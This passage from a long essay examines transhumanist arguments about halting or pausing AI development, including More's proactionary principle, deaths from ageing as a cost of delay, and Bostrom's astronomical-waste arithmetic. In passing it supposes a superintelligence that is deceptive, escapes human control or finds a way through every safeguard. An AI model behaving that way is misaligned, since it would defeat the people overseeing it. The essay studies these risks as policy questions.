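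If a halt could also end in extinction, nobody could learn from that mistake either, and the choice would depend on which risk was larger. The natural risk of extinction is small over the length of any likely pause, since mammal species typically last about a million years. Engineered germs are a more serious worry, but they are mainly a reason to work on vaccines and detection. In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, Rubin (2008) objected that this arms-race reasoning shows that restraint is difficult, but not that it is impossible or undesirable. He pointed out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have partly failed, but few people therefore favour putting the plans on the web.

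A better reply is that people can learn from smaller versions of a technology. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wanted to release less powerful systems first to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". This helps if the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. But testing an AI too weak to escape human control cannot show whether a stronger one would escape. Developers would also have to stop when they saw a warning, so the plan depends on being able to impose a restriction later.

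Mindplex reports that in the January 2026 debate, Yudkowsky demanded perfect safety, while his opponents preferred a "Swiss Cheese" approach, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that one may stop what another misses. This works well against random accidents, but it is less reassuring against a superintelligence that could look for a way through every safeguard.

### Fuller and Lipinska

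Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska developed More's procedure into a political programme. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), they predicted that the division between proactionary and precautionary politics would replace that between left and right. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller said he would make the proactionary principle the general rule and allow precaution as an exception that its supporters must justify case by case. He thought European Union law did roughly the opposite.

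Fuller gave the state a much larger role than More did. He admired the New Deal and the social programmes of the 1960s as government experiments, and wanted to compensate people harmed by experiments. In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith welcomed this attention to fairness, but noted that members of the public have very unequal information for judging scientific risks. In Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller also discussed research ships outside territorial waters where volunteers could join experiments too risky for ordinary approval. The volunteers' consent would not cover risks to other people.

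Compensation also requires survivors. A review that the Genetic Literacy Project republished quotes the book as saying that proactionaries might seek "long-term benefits for survivors" of a regime that permitted many harms. Fuller dealt with extinction mainly by doubting that it was likely. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's treatment of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and precautionary. He thought a disaster that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everyone, and saw such disruption as an opportunity. His main example was the Cold War, when planning for nuclear attack helped to produce the internet. But the attack never came, so the example shows that preparing for a catastrophe can be valuable, which Bostrom could accept.

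The disagreement shows that transhumanists with similar hopes could take opposite attitudes to risk. Bostrom did not support a halt either. Fuller acknowledged this in a later IEET essay, but wrote that warnings like Bostrom's had made some observers wonder whether stopping AI research would be better.

### Artificial intelligence since 2023

More himself applied the principle to AI in a June 2023 exchange with Wood, where he wrote that it covered all the risks of AI. He wanted to rely on existing liability law, product recalls and insurance, and opposed a central "Department of AI" because he expected it to regulate badly. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid ordinary accidents, but nobody would be left to sue or to pay after human extinction.

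The two men also disagreed about how to estimate the probability of disaster, which matters a great deal under More's sixth rule. More's essay had cited a list of eight conditions, including that the AI be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself, all of which would supposedly have to hold for disaster to occur. If each had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all eight would be about 0.4 percent. Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so the probabilities should be added. A full estimate does both, multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each route to disaster and then adding the results for the separate routes, allowing for overlap. More admitted that he had been uneasy about the multiplication, and agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks.

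Ronald Bailey, a keynote participant at the 2004 summit, opposed the 2023 pause letter on similar grounds without naming the principle. He objected that the letter's demand for confidence in advance would require "nearly perfect foresight" and listed past predictions of catastrophe that had failed. These failures are a reason for some scepticism, but such a list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

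In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) took the precautionary side and wanted companies to show that their AI products were safe before releasing them. It may be impossible to prove beforehand that superintelligence is safe or that it is dangerous, in which case whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose the argument.

More's principle can allow a halt to AI development. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 30 percent could meet its condition about probability and severity, count all the lost benefits, and still conclude that development should stop. They would have to keep the halt as narrow as possible and set a date to reconsider it, so a pause would fit the principle more easily than an indefinite halt. More's opposition to a halt therefore depended on his estimates and his presumption in favour of innovation, as well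 as on counting the lost benefits.

He gave both kinds of reason in the 2013 chapter. Prohibition "rarely works", he wrote, and "When it does, it abolishes the benefits of technologies." The second is a reason based on values, but he was discussing products such as drugs and pesticides, so it is weaker evidence of what he would have thought about a working treaty to prevent extinction.

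## Deaths from ageing as a cost of delay

Many transhumanists thought the greatest benefit a restriction on AI might cost was an end to death from old age. More had called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity. Others put a daily figure on the loss and made it into an argument against delay:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and the diseases it brings.
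2. A superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.
3. So each day's delay in building one costs most of those people their lives.

Some writers also blame whoever causes the delay. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, which attacks the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, argues that suffocating AI "will kill people" whom new drugs could have saved.

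This objection to a halt rests on values, and it gets stronger the better the halt works, because a ban that everyone ignored would delay nothing and so would cause no additional deaths.

### Yudkowsky, de Grey and Bostrom

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". The message announcing it, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), advertised its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quoted the essay's opening, in which Yudkowsky argued that computing speed doubles every two years, but once AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of *their* time. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the endless series takes four years in total. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the processing power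 of a human brain in 2021, and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." One of his reasons was that about 150,000 people die worldwide every day.

Yudkowsky later gave a reason for haste other than ageing. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to "outrace nanotechnology", which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, and thought that billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure". He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed. By then his argument against restrictions was about human survival, though the daily deaths may still have influenced him. On his website, he now asks readers to treat anything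 from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, so these texts are poor evidence of his later views.

Aubrey de Grey also cited deaths from ageing, usually putting them at about 100,000 a day, but he did so to campaign for medical research. He argued that ageing is a build-up of damage in cells and tissues, and that doctors could keep people young by repairing it periodically, even without fully understanding how it arises. His programme, which he called "strategies for engineered negligible senescence" (SENS), did not depend on superintelligence. He cofounded the Methuselah Foundation to raise money for such work.

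Bostrom (2005) used a fairy tale, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, to make the case against ageing. A dragon demands 10,000 people a day, and later 100,000. The king builds a railway to deliver them on time, and one of his advisers says that people fulfil their nature by being eaten. Engineers work out how to kill the dragon with a missile, but their petition goes astray while the king is hunting a tiger that killed one farmer. Once he agrees, the project takes twelve years. When the dragon falls, the king asks why they started so late.

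In the moral that follows, Bostrom explained that the dragon stands for ageing. He wrote that if a cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada would die in the extra year, at a rate of about 70 a minute. That is roughly 100,000 a day, lower than Yudkowsky's figure because it counts only deaths from ageing. The fable became popular with longevity campaigners, who wanted more money and more public support for biology. Methuselah Foundation's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* describes it as a call to action, and Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant* says each year of delay means fifty million deaths.

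Bostrom never mentions AI in the fable, and he gives his king a good reason to wait. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist reports that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king tells her to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean 146 million more deaths, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. Afterwards, the king regrets the years he wasted before the project began.

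The missile is also much less dangerous than superintelligence might be, because if it misses, the survivors can build another. Readers can therefore accept the fable's case for urgency and still favour a long delay before anyone launches a superintelligence.

Of these three early campaigners against death, only Yudkowsky was then using the argument to speed up AI development. Bostrom applied it to AI two decades after the fable, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which described forgoing superintelligence as a path on which 170,000 people die every day. He expected superintelligence to develop therapies that would restore the old and sick to youthful health.

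### How much safety a year's delay must buy

Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that delay does harm, not that it is wrong. The harm may be justified if the delay makes extinction less likely.

Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die each year, and f the share of those deaths that AI would prevent. Let t be the length of the delay in years, and r the amount by which it reduces the probability of extinction. The delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

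rN > fDt.

At 170,000 deaths a day, D is about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent all of them, f is 1. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year delay then saves as many lives in expectation as it loses if it reduces the risk of extinction by 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation, which justifies a delay of about 16 months.

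This calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, including deaths from car crashes, murders and wars. If it prevented only the 100,000 or so deaths a day from ageing, f would be about 0.6, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 27 months. The calculation also leaves out future generations, in line with a person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, which includes them, even a small reduction in risk could justify a very long delay.

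Counting deaths also treats the loss of an 85-year-old as equal to the loss of a child. That is reasonable if both would otherwise have lived for many centuries, but not if AI brings only modest medical progress. Suppose AI gave everyone ten extra years of life, on top of the 40 or so the average person has left. In a year's delay, 62 million people would then lose ten years each, or 620 million years of life in total. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people would lose about 50 years each, or 410 billion in total. On these assumptions, avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk would justify a delay of more than six years. The argument for haste therefore depends heavily on AI defeating ageing rather than just improving medicine, which is why Bostrom's 2026 calculations use life expectancy instead of a count of deaths.

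Estimates of the danger differ widely. Émile Torres, a philosopher critical of transhumanism, cites Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and Yudkowsky's of more than 95 percent for annihilation. If all of the risk Ord describes were a risk of extinction and a delay could eliminate it, a delay of up to about 13 years would be worthwhile. But a delay may remove only a little of the risk. Lowering it from 10 to 8 percent would justify a delay of less than three years, so a ten-year pause that achieved only this would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If Yudkowsky is right and a delay could halve the risk, the formula would allow about 60 years. By the end of that period, though, many of the people dying would have been born after the delay began, and on a person-affecting view their deaths would not count.

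Two people who agree about the value of every life can therefore disagree about a halt because one expects safety research to progress quickly and the other expects no progress.

### Would AI end ageing?

Optimists expect AI to speed up science as a whole. Kurzweil, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), forecast that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the usual rate. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, forecasts more modestly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

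Even with faster thinking, researchers have to give a treatment to people and wait to learn whether it lengthens human life. They can save time by testing it on mice, which live for two or three years, or by measuring chemical signs of ageing in the blood, but a treatment that works in mice may fail in people, and better blood test results do not guarantee a longer life. A superintelligence might understand the body well enough to need fewer trials, but nobody yet knows how many fewer.

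AI had already helped with parts of the work by 2025. That year Insilico Medicine reported a 12-week trial, in 71 patients, of a drug it had developed with AI for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. Lung function improved in patients on the highest dose and declined slightly in those on a placebo. OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised AI model had redesigned proteins that return adult cells to a more youthful state, and that the new versions worked much better than the natural ones in laboratory dishes. These are real advances in treating one disease of old age and in handling cells, but neither showed that a treatment slows ageing in a living person. They are therefore much stronger evidence that AI will help medicine than that it will soon abolish death from old age.

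The slow pace of medical trials is a weak objection to the argument that delaying superintelligence would lead to more deaths from ageing. Suppose that treatments would take twenty years to develop after superintelligence arrived. If it arrived a year later, the treatments would also come a year later, and a year's worth of people who could have lived would die. About as many people would die because of the delay as if the cure came immediately, though they would be different people, dying two decades later. This assumes that the extra time doesn't let somebody find a cure in another way.

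### Other ways to a cure

If medical researchers would end ageing in 2070 without superintelligence, the only extra deaths a halt to AI could cause are those before 2070. De Grey's campaign rested on the hope that they could do it much sooner. In his notes to the fable, Bostrom cites a straw poll, reported by de Grey, at a 2003 congress of scientists who study ageing. Most participants thought it probable, or at least "not improbable", that researchers would be able to rejuvenate middle-aged mice comprehensively within 10 to 20 years. Twenty years later nobody had done so, which strengthens the argument for AI because it suggests that human researchers may be slow without it.

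The two hopes partly compete. A permanent halt to AI would end the hope of a cure for someone who thinks only superintelligence can defeat ageing, but not for someone who trusts de Grey's plan. Yudkowsky was close to the first position in 2001. In a discussion on the extropians list about how to campaign for longer lives, he wrote that he would happily give a "cast-iron guarantee" that things would be settled by 2030. Anyone that confident had little reason to work on ageing research in mice.

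The number of deaths a halt would cause also depends on which systems it covers. Drug discovery can use specialised AI systems that predict the shapes of proteins or design molecules, and a ban on superintelligence need not cover them. The pause proposed in 2023 covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so existing tools for drug research would have stayed in use. To show that the pause would kill people, Pessimists Archive would need to show that medicine depended on the larger systems and that six months without new ones would have delayed cures. Delaying the end of all death by six months would have meant about 31 million more deaths, while slowing a few drug projects by a few weeks would have meant a tiny fraction of that number.

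### Is delaying a cure like killing?

Most people think killing is worse than letting someone die. A swimmer who refuses to attempt a dangerous rescue does less wrong than someone who pushes a child into the water. A government that enforces a halt to AI development is more like someone who stops a willing swimmer from attempting the rescue.

It can still be right to hold back a rescuer. Suppose a man wants to open a dam to float a stranded boat free, but the flood might drown the town below. The police may stop him even though the people on the boat will die, and few would say the police had killed them. Whether a halt to AI resembles this case depends on how dangerous AI is, so saying that a halt would "kill" people does not settle whether it is wrong.

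Anyone who does give special weight to killing should apply it to both sides of the comparison. If developers built an AI that killed everyone, they would have caused those deaths, whereas nobody would have killed the people who died of old age during a pause. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky doubted that AI researchers felt the reality of "six billion bodies falling, at their own hands". If one killing is as bad as two deaths that somebody failed to prevent, each percentage point of extinction risk justifies a delay of 32 months instead of 16. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, would keep the figure at 16.

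Jeff Kaufman raised a different doubt in *Not Very Anti-Death*. If the Earth can support only so many people, ending death would not increase the number alive at any one time. For someone who cares only about how much good life there is, ending death might therefore gain little, although Kaufman allowed that it would spare people the loss of their friends and families. The objection has less force on a person-affecting view, because someone who dies loses centuries she could have had, and the birth of another person does not compensate her. Bostrom considered overpopulation in the fable's moral and thought that people might have children later, use resources more efficiently or eventually settle in space.

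### Who would get the treatments

Existing drugs can cure most cases of tuberculosis, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. A cure for ageing could meet the same obstacles of price, distance and bad government. *singularity principles*, a set of notes on David Wood's blog, raises the worry that a few "oligarchs" will own the most capable AI, that most other people will have no economic value to them, and that they may not care to share the abundance.

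A cure for ageing could plausibly reach everyone if the people who control the AI want that, or if others can make them provide it. Drugs usually become cheap once patents expire, and a superintelligence that could cure ageing could presumably also make the cure cheaply and work out how to distribute it. Governments that pay for decades of care for the old would save money by keeping people young. But if the treatment reached only half of those who needed it, a year's delay would cause half as many deaths, and people in the poorest countries would be sharing the risk of extinction for a benefit they might never receive.

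### The wish not to die just before the cure

So far the argument has been altruistic, since it counts everyone's death equally. Many people also have a personal motive, because they don't want to be among the last generation to die. In *How much should we value life?*, a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded in 2009, reasoned that if the singularity gives a person even a 10 percent chance of living for 100,000 years, that person can expect 10,000 more years on average, and should take far more care to stay alive than people normally do.

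The acceptable delay differs between the two versions. Bostrom estimates that a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying in a given year. If that chance stayed at 0.07 percent, a 22-year-old who cared only about surviving should accept a delay of about fourteen years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. An 80-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is around 5 percent, should accept about ten weeks. An altruist of either age who used the worldwide figures would accept 16 months.

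This difference helps somewhat in judging motives. In 1996 Yudkowsky was seventeen and expected computers to match the brain in 2021, when he would be about forty. He had little reason to fear dying first, so his haste probably came more from concern about other people's deaths and eagerness for the singularity than from worry about his own lifespan. Kurzweil was over fifty when he answered Joy. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage*, a book of health advice subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". He plainly hoped to live until ageing could be cured, but that does not show this was why he opposed relinquishment, and he gave several other reasons.

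*varieties of doom*, another LessWrong essay, makes a much broader claim about motive, describing the whole community as driven by the quest to defeat death. Most members, it says, use the hope of a good singularity to hold off their fear of dying, and if that hope fails they have to face ordinary old age again. This is one observer's interpretation of other people's motives, and it cannot by itself explain opposition to a halt, because the same essay describes people who still believe in "the glorious transhumanist future" while actively opposing the AI development that might bring it about. A person who expects to live for 10,000 years if all goes well would lose those years whether they died a month before the cure or a badly designed AI killed everyone.

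## Astronomical waste and the value lost by waiting

On the impersonal view, the people who die during a delay are only a small part of the loss, because this view also counts everyone who might have lived if progress had come sooner. Many transhumanists expected humanity's descendants to settle other stars. If they do, each year of delay wastes a year of those stars' energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated this loss and found it enormous, but concluded that people should put safety before speed.

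### How many lives the stars could support

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and once it has dispersed nobody can recover it. Bostrom estimated what people could do with the energy of the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and about 10¹³ stars. He supposed that with advanced nanotechnology, people could build computers around each star with a combined speed of 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, and he thought that simulating a person's surroundings convincingly would not take much more. The supercluster could then run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

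This estimate assumes that simulated people would be conscious and that engineers could build the computers. Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that needs neither assumption. If ten billion biological people lived around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives per second, compared with about two actual deaths per second on Earth.

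The supercluster would hold 10¹⁵ times as many people on the first estimate as on the second, but Bostrom wrote that for his purposes it mattered only that the numbers were huge. In fact, his main conclusion doesn't depend on the number of lives at all.

### Safety before speed

If settling the supercluster one second earlier creates at least ten trillion lives, few other good deeds can do as much good as speeding up technology. Bostrom acknowledged that this looks like an argument for the greatest possible urgency. But a disaster that ended humanity would prevent all future lives, not only those lost to a delay.

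Let T be the number of years for which the resources would last, t the length of a delay, and r the amount by which the delay reduces existential risk. If each year of settlement is worth about as much as any other, the delay loses a share t/T of the total value and gains a share r. It is worthwhile if

r > t/T, or equivalently t < rT.

The number of lives per second affects the gain and the loss equally, so it cancels out. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years". The calculation that counted only living people gave about 16 months for the same reduction.

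The *Astronomical waste* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, reaches a similar result from the age of the universe. The universe has existed for roughly ten billion years, so its resources are probably not decaying by much more than one part in ten billion each year. A decade's delay would therefore lose about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth, a million times as much. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but the entry notes that writers now usually use it to mean the loss from extinction.

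Bostrom advised utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, to replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with the simpler "Minimize existential risk!" In his earlier paper on existential risks, he had called a similar rule of thumb "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an okay outcome.

This reverses some of the earlier conclusions about a pause. When only the living count, a ten-year pause that lowers the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 percent loses more lives than it saves. On the impersonal view, the same reduction would justify waiting twenty million years. Hope for a cosmic future therefore gives people a reason to support a temporary halt if it lowers the risk. Someone who holds that hope but opposes a temporary halt must have another reason, such as doubting that the halt would work, reduce the risk, or ever end.

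### Why speed matters more to the living

Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who cares about everyone who exists or will exist, but doesn't count it as a loss if possible people never come to exist. In practice, this utilitarian would care almost entirely about people alive now, because any decision with large effects changes when people conceive, and so which children are born. The decision doesn't make later generations worse off, since without it other people would have lived instead.

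If no one alive today will survive to use the stars, people would lose about 40 years of life each, on average, in a sudden extinction. Bostrom compared this loss to world poverty, hunger and disease. It would be a very important concern but would not override all others.

Bostrom thought it would be overconfident, however, to put the chance of some living people reaching that future below about 1 percent. A singularity or a cure for ageing might come in time, and experts have a poor record of forecasting technology. The value of a 1 percent chance depends on how much good vast resources could do for one person. He observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason for these to become much less valuable as people gained more of them.

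People alive today could lose something immensely valuable if extinction or old age kills them before humanity settles other galaxies. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should therefore emphasise speed, and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A total utilitarian, who adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, would always choose safety over speed when the two conflict. Both may hope for the same settled galaxies, but only the person-affecting utilitarian cares whether today's people are among those who get there.

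In a paper on existential risks a year earlier, Bostrom noted that many people want very much to live long enough to become posthuman. He left open whether a future must include most people now alive to count as "desirable." If it must, he reasoned, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential catastrophe, unless medicine or the freezing of bodies preserved those people until then.

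### When waiting is dangerous

The figure of ten million years assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime, a total utilitarian may also want to hurry. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) shows how much difference this makes. Let x be the chance that a superintelligence launched now would end humanity, and suppose that safety research reduces x by a fraction k each year. Let b be the yearly chance that something else ends humanity first. Waiting another year gains about kx in the chance of success and loses about b(1 − x), so the best time to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

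x = b/(k + b).

In Binder's example, k is 10 percent and b is 0.1 percent, so humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If the risk starts at 30 percent, reaching that level takes a little over thirty years. The model also implies that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system remains, because extinction is certain if it waits forever.

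A government that cares mainly about its own survival would launch sooner. If it saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would accept a risk of about 9 percent from superintelligence. Binder concluded that spreading a safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it lowered the risk just enough to tempt such governments to launch.

Bostrom had given a similar reason for haste in his paper on existential risks. He wanted superintelligence early because it could advise on policy and help people build defences against nanotechnology. He described the dangers of superintelligence as ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". Yudkowsky's 1999 plan to outrace nanotechnology relied on much the same argument. Both men were hopeful about superintelligence, but this argument for speed is about survival and would appeal to anyone who shared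 their estimates of the risks. The argument is weaker if the other dangers are smaller than they thought, or if superintelligence is by far the greatest danger.

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows another way that hurrying can gain nothing. If humanity will end at a fixed date, reaching an advanced civilisation a year sooner gives people an extra year of it. But if some technology will destroy humanity soon after its discovery, faster progress also brings the end forward, and people may lose more than they gain. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be that technology has no reason to want it sooner.

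### A halt that never ended

Besides extinction, Bostrom counted what he called a "crunch" as an existential catastrophe. In a crunch, human life continues but people can never develop into posthumans, by which he meant beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives. One of his examples was a world government, perhaps run by a religious or ecological movement, that stops technological progress and can prevent rebellion through surveillance or mind control.

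The numbers in *Astronomical Waste* make permanent confinement to Earth look almost as bad as extinction. Ten billion people might live on Earth at a time for the next billion years. That would be a wonderful achievement by most standards, but it is only one ten-trillionth of the population the supercluster could support on Bostrom's lower estimate. A total utilitarian should therefore prefer a 99 percent risk of extinction to permanent confinement, if survival meant colonizing the supercluster. Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the same arithmetic that allows a delay of ten million years.

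But a permanent ban on superintelligence would not necessarily confine people to Earth. The lower estimate assumes ordinary human bodies, and people might reach other stars slowly without machines smarter than they are. They might also become posthuman by other means, such as improving their own intelligence, which Bostrom wanted to encourage. A ban would be a crunch only if superintelligence proved necessary, or if enforcing the ban meant suppressing much other technology.

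Transhumanist values also affect which futures count as catastrophes. Joy preferred a future founded on fraternity to one of near immortality, and might have called a billion years of good human life on Earth a success. Bostrom judged that such a future would be a catastrophe, and this value judgment is a reason against a permanent halt.

In 2002, Bostrom gave practical reasons for not relying on bans. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Like Merkle, he thought even a nearly complete ban might not be enough, since a single breach could be fatal if the technology was a destructive self-copying machine. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

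Bostrom also supported using force to uphold a temporary restriction. If someone developed an assembler before anyone had a defence against dangerous replicators, he wanted countries to limit its use, monitor one another, and threaten or attack any state that refused to join. Max More opposed this kind of coercion. Bostrom evidently found some restrictions tolerable even if they slowed progress, and his case for treating superintelligence differently depended on its being both unavoidable and useful against other threats.

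### Would a pause become permanent?

Since the impersonal view tolerates very long delays, it makes the length of a pause much less important than whether it will end. Let p be the chance of a good future without a pause, g the amount by which a pause would raise it, and c the chance that the pause never ends. If a permanent halt is about as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile when

(1 − c)(p + g) > p, or equivalently c < g/(p + g).

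If a pause would raise the chance of a good future from 70 to 80 percent, it is worth having as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below 12.5 percent. If it would raise the chance of a good future only to 72 percent, the limit is a little under 3 percent. Someone who expects little from safety research should therefore worry much more that a pause will become permanent.

In 2002, Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than sudden extinction. But he was writing about a world where technology was advancing quickly, and he added that people should study crunches more closely if development slowed substantially. We can therefore infer little from his estimate about the chance of stagnation after a worldwide ban. By 2026 he was more concerned. He warned that an international prohibition was especially likely to become permanent, because nobody outside it could continue development,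 and that decision-makers might keep hesitating to launch.

A fifty-year delay would be a disaster for many people now alive, but on the impersonal view it would hardly matter. To destroy most of the value in Bostrom's calculation, a ban would have to last for hundreds of millions of years or put humanity on a course it could never leave. Many societies have stagnated for long periods, as he noted, but others kept developing. A global authority with very advanced surveillance might stop development everywhere, but a treaty that governments can leave, with inspections of large computing centres, seems much less likely to do so.

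The fear that a halt would become permanent also conflicts with the claim that nobody can enforce one. Merkle's 0.01 percent, who would go on developing a banned technology, would also keep the ban from lasting forever. Someone can consistently believe that people would probably evade a ban and that it has a small chance of becoming permanent, but not that both outcomes are very likely. The more someone opposes a halt because it might become permanent, the less they can rely on the argument that it is unenforceable.

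### Discounting later lives

*Astronomical Waste* counts a life in the distant future as much as a life today. Economists often give later benefits less weight, and even a low discount rate greatly changes the result. At 1 percent a year, each year's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 1 percent, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth only about one year of delay, less than the 16 months it is worth when only people alive today are counted.

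At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, settling the stars would hardly matter. A life lived in a thousand years would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today. The Virgo Supercluster is about 110 million light years across, so settlers could not reach most of it for tens of millions of years, and lives lived that far in the future would count for practically nothing.

Utilitarians commonly reply that a person's happiness is no less real because of its date. We discount future money because money can earn interest, but that reason doesn't apply to future people. *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* quotes Ord describing the resulting case for progress as one based on impatience, on "merely getting to the good stuff sooner". Bostrom thought his argument could still hold with some discounting, and admitted that utilitarians might have to allow it if their actions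 could affect infinitely many people. The rate would have to be tiny for the argument to hold. At one part in a million per year, reducing risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 10,000 years.

### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Someone who is never conceived does not suffer or miss anything, so it is odd to describe an empty supercluster as a loss of ten trillion lives per second. Many people feel a duty to help living people but not to create as many happy people as possible. If they are right, most of the loss Bostrom calculated disappears.

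Yet most people would think it terrible if everyone became infertile tomorrow, even if everyone alive today had a long and happy life. This suggests that they care about more than the people alive today, though not necessarily about the number of future people. They may want their children to have children, or science, music and their own countries to continue. Bostrom pointed out that his argument also applies to values other than happiness, such as friendship, noble character and the appreciation of beauty, as long as more of them is better and it doesn't matter when they occur.

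A person who wants humanity to continue but doesn't care whether it fills the galaxy has more reason to support a halt than either of Bostrom's utilitarians. Such a person considers extinction far worse than eight billion deaths but would accept a permanent halt that left people flourishing on Earth. Many people who have no interest in transhumanism probably think roughly like this.

Bostrom also assumed that the future lives would be worth living. He considered this a modest assumption, because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably give its members decent lives. But it might not choose to, just as rich countries could afford to treat farm animals much better but don't. If a settled galaxy might contain great suffering, that is another reason to take time deciding what kind of civilisation to send there.

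### How long will the future last?

The figure of ten million years also depends on humanity lasting long enough to use the stars. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) estimates that humanity has a little over 200,000 years left if it survives only as long as a typical mammal species, but that the Earth could remain habitable for a billion years and new stars could form for trillions. If humanity has 200,000 years left, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 2,000 years.

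If humanity faced a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about 500 years, and reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth only five years of delay. People who expect a long future usually answer that the present is a "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe this in *Existential Risk and Growth* as the claim that civilisation will either secure lasting stability or perish during a dangerous period that happens only once. An earlier model by Aschenbrenner gives a reason to expect stability. In it, societies spend more on safety as they get richer, so the risk first rises and then falls.

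David Thorstad doubts that model, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. The model attributes the danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, and it assumes that enough work on safety will reduce the risks. Thorstad's objection removes much of the reason for treating existential risk as overwhelmingly important, but it does not make haste attractive on the impersonal view, because a short future is also worth less to reach.

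Putting safety before everything else also assumes that futures are either very good or very bad. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and argues that the rule depends heavily on it. If many outcomes lie in between, it also matters which values people build into AI, who controls it and how fairly they share what it produces. A world that never built superintelligence might be one of these intermediate outcomes, better than most futures in which a few people owned it.

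## Friendly AI as a route to utopia

Yudkowsky took several years to move from prioritizing speed to prioritizing safety, a step Bostrom reasoned through in a single paper. When Yudkowsky began writing about Friendly AI, around 2000, he wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as he could, and he saw the danger as an engineering problem to solve on the way. By 2010 he and his colleagues described their institute's purpose as preventing a catastrophe. He opposed halting AI development in both periods, though for somewhat different reasons.

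### "As fast as possible"

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to do so. Under the principle "Apotheosis", which means becoming godlike, he described "the true Utopia", in which every human being would go on growing in mind and character forever. He wanted to solve "all the problems of the world", including child abuse, poverty and old age, and added, "That's how I got into this in the first place."

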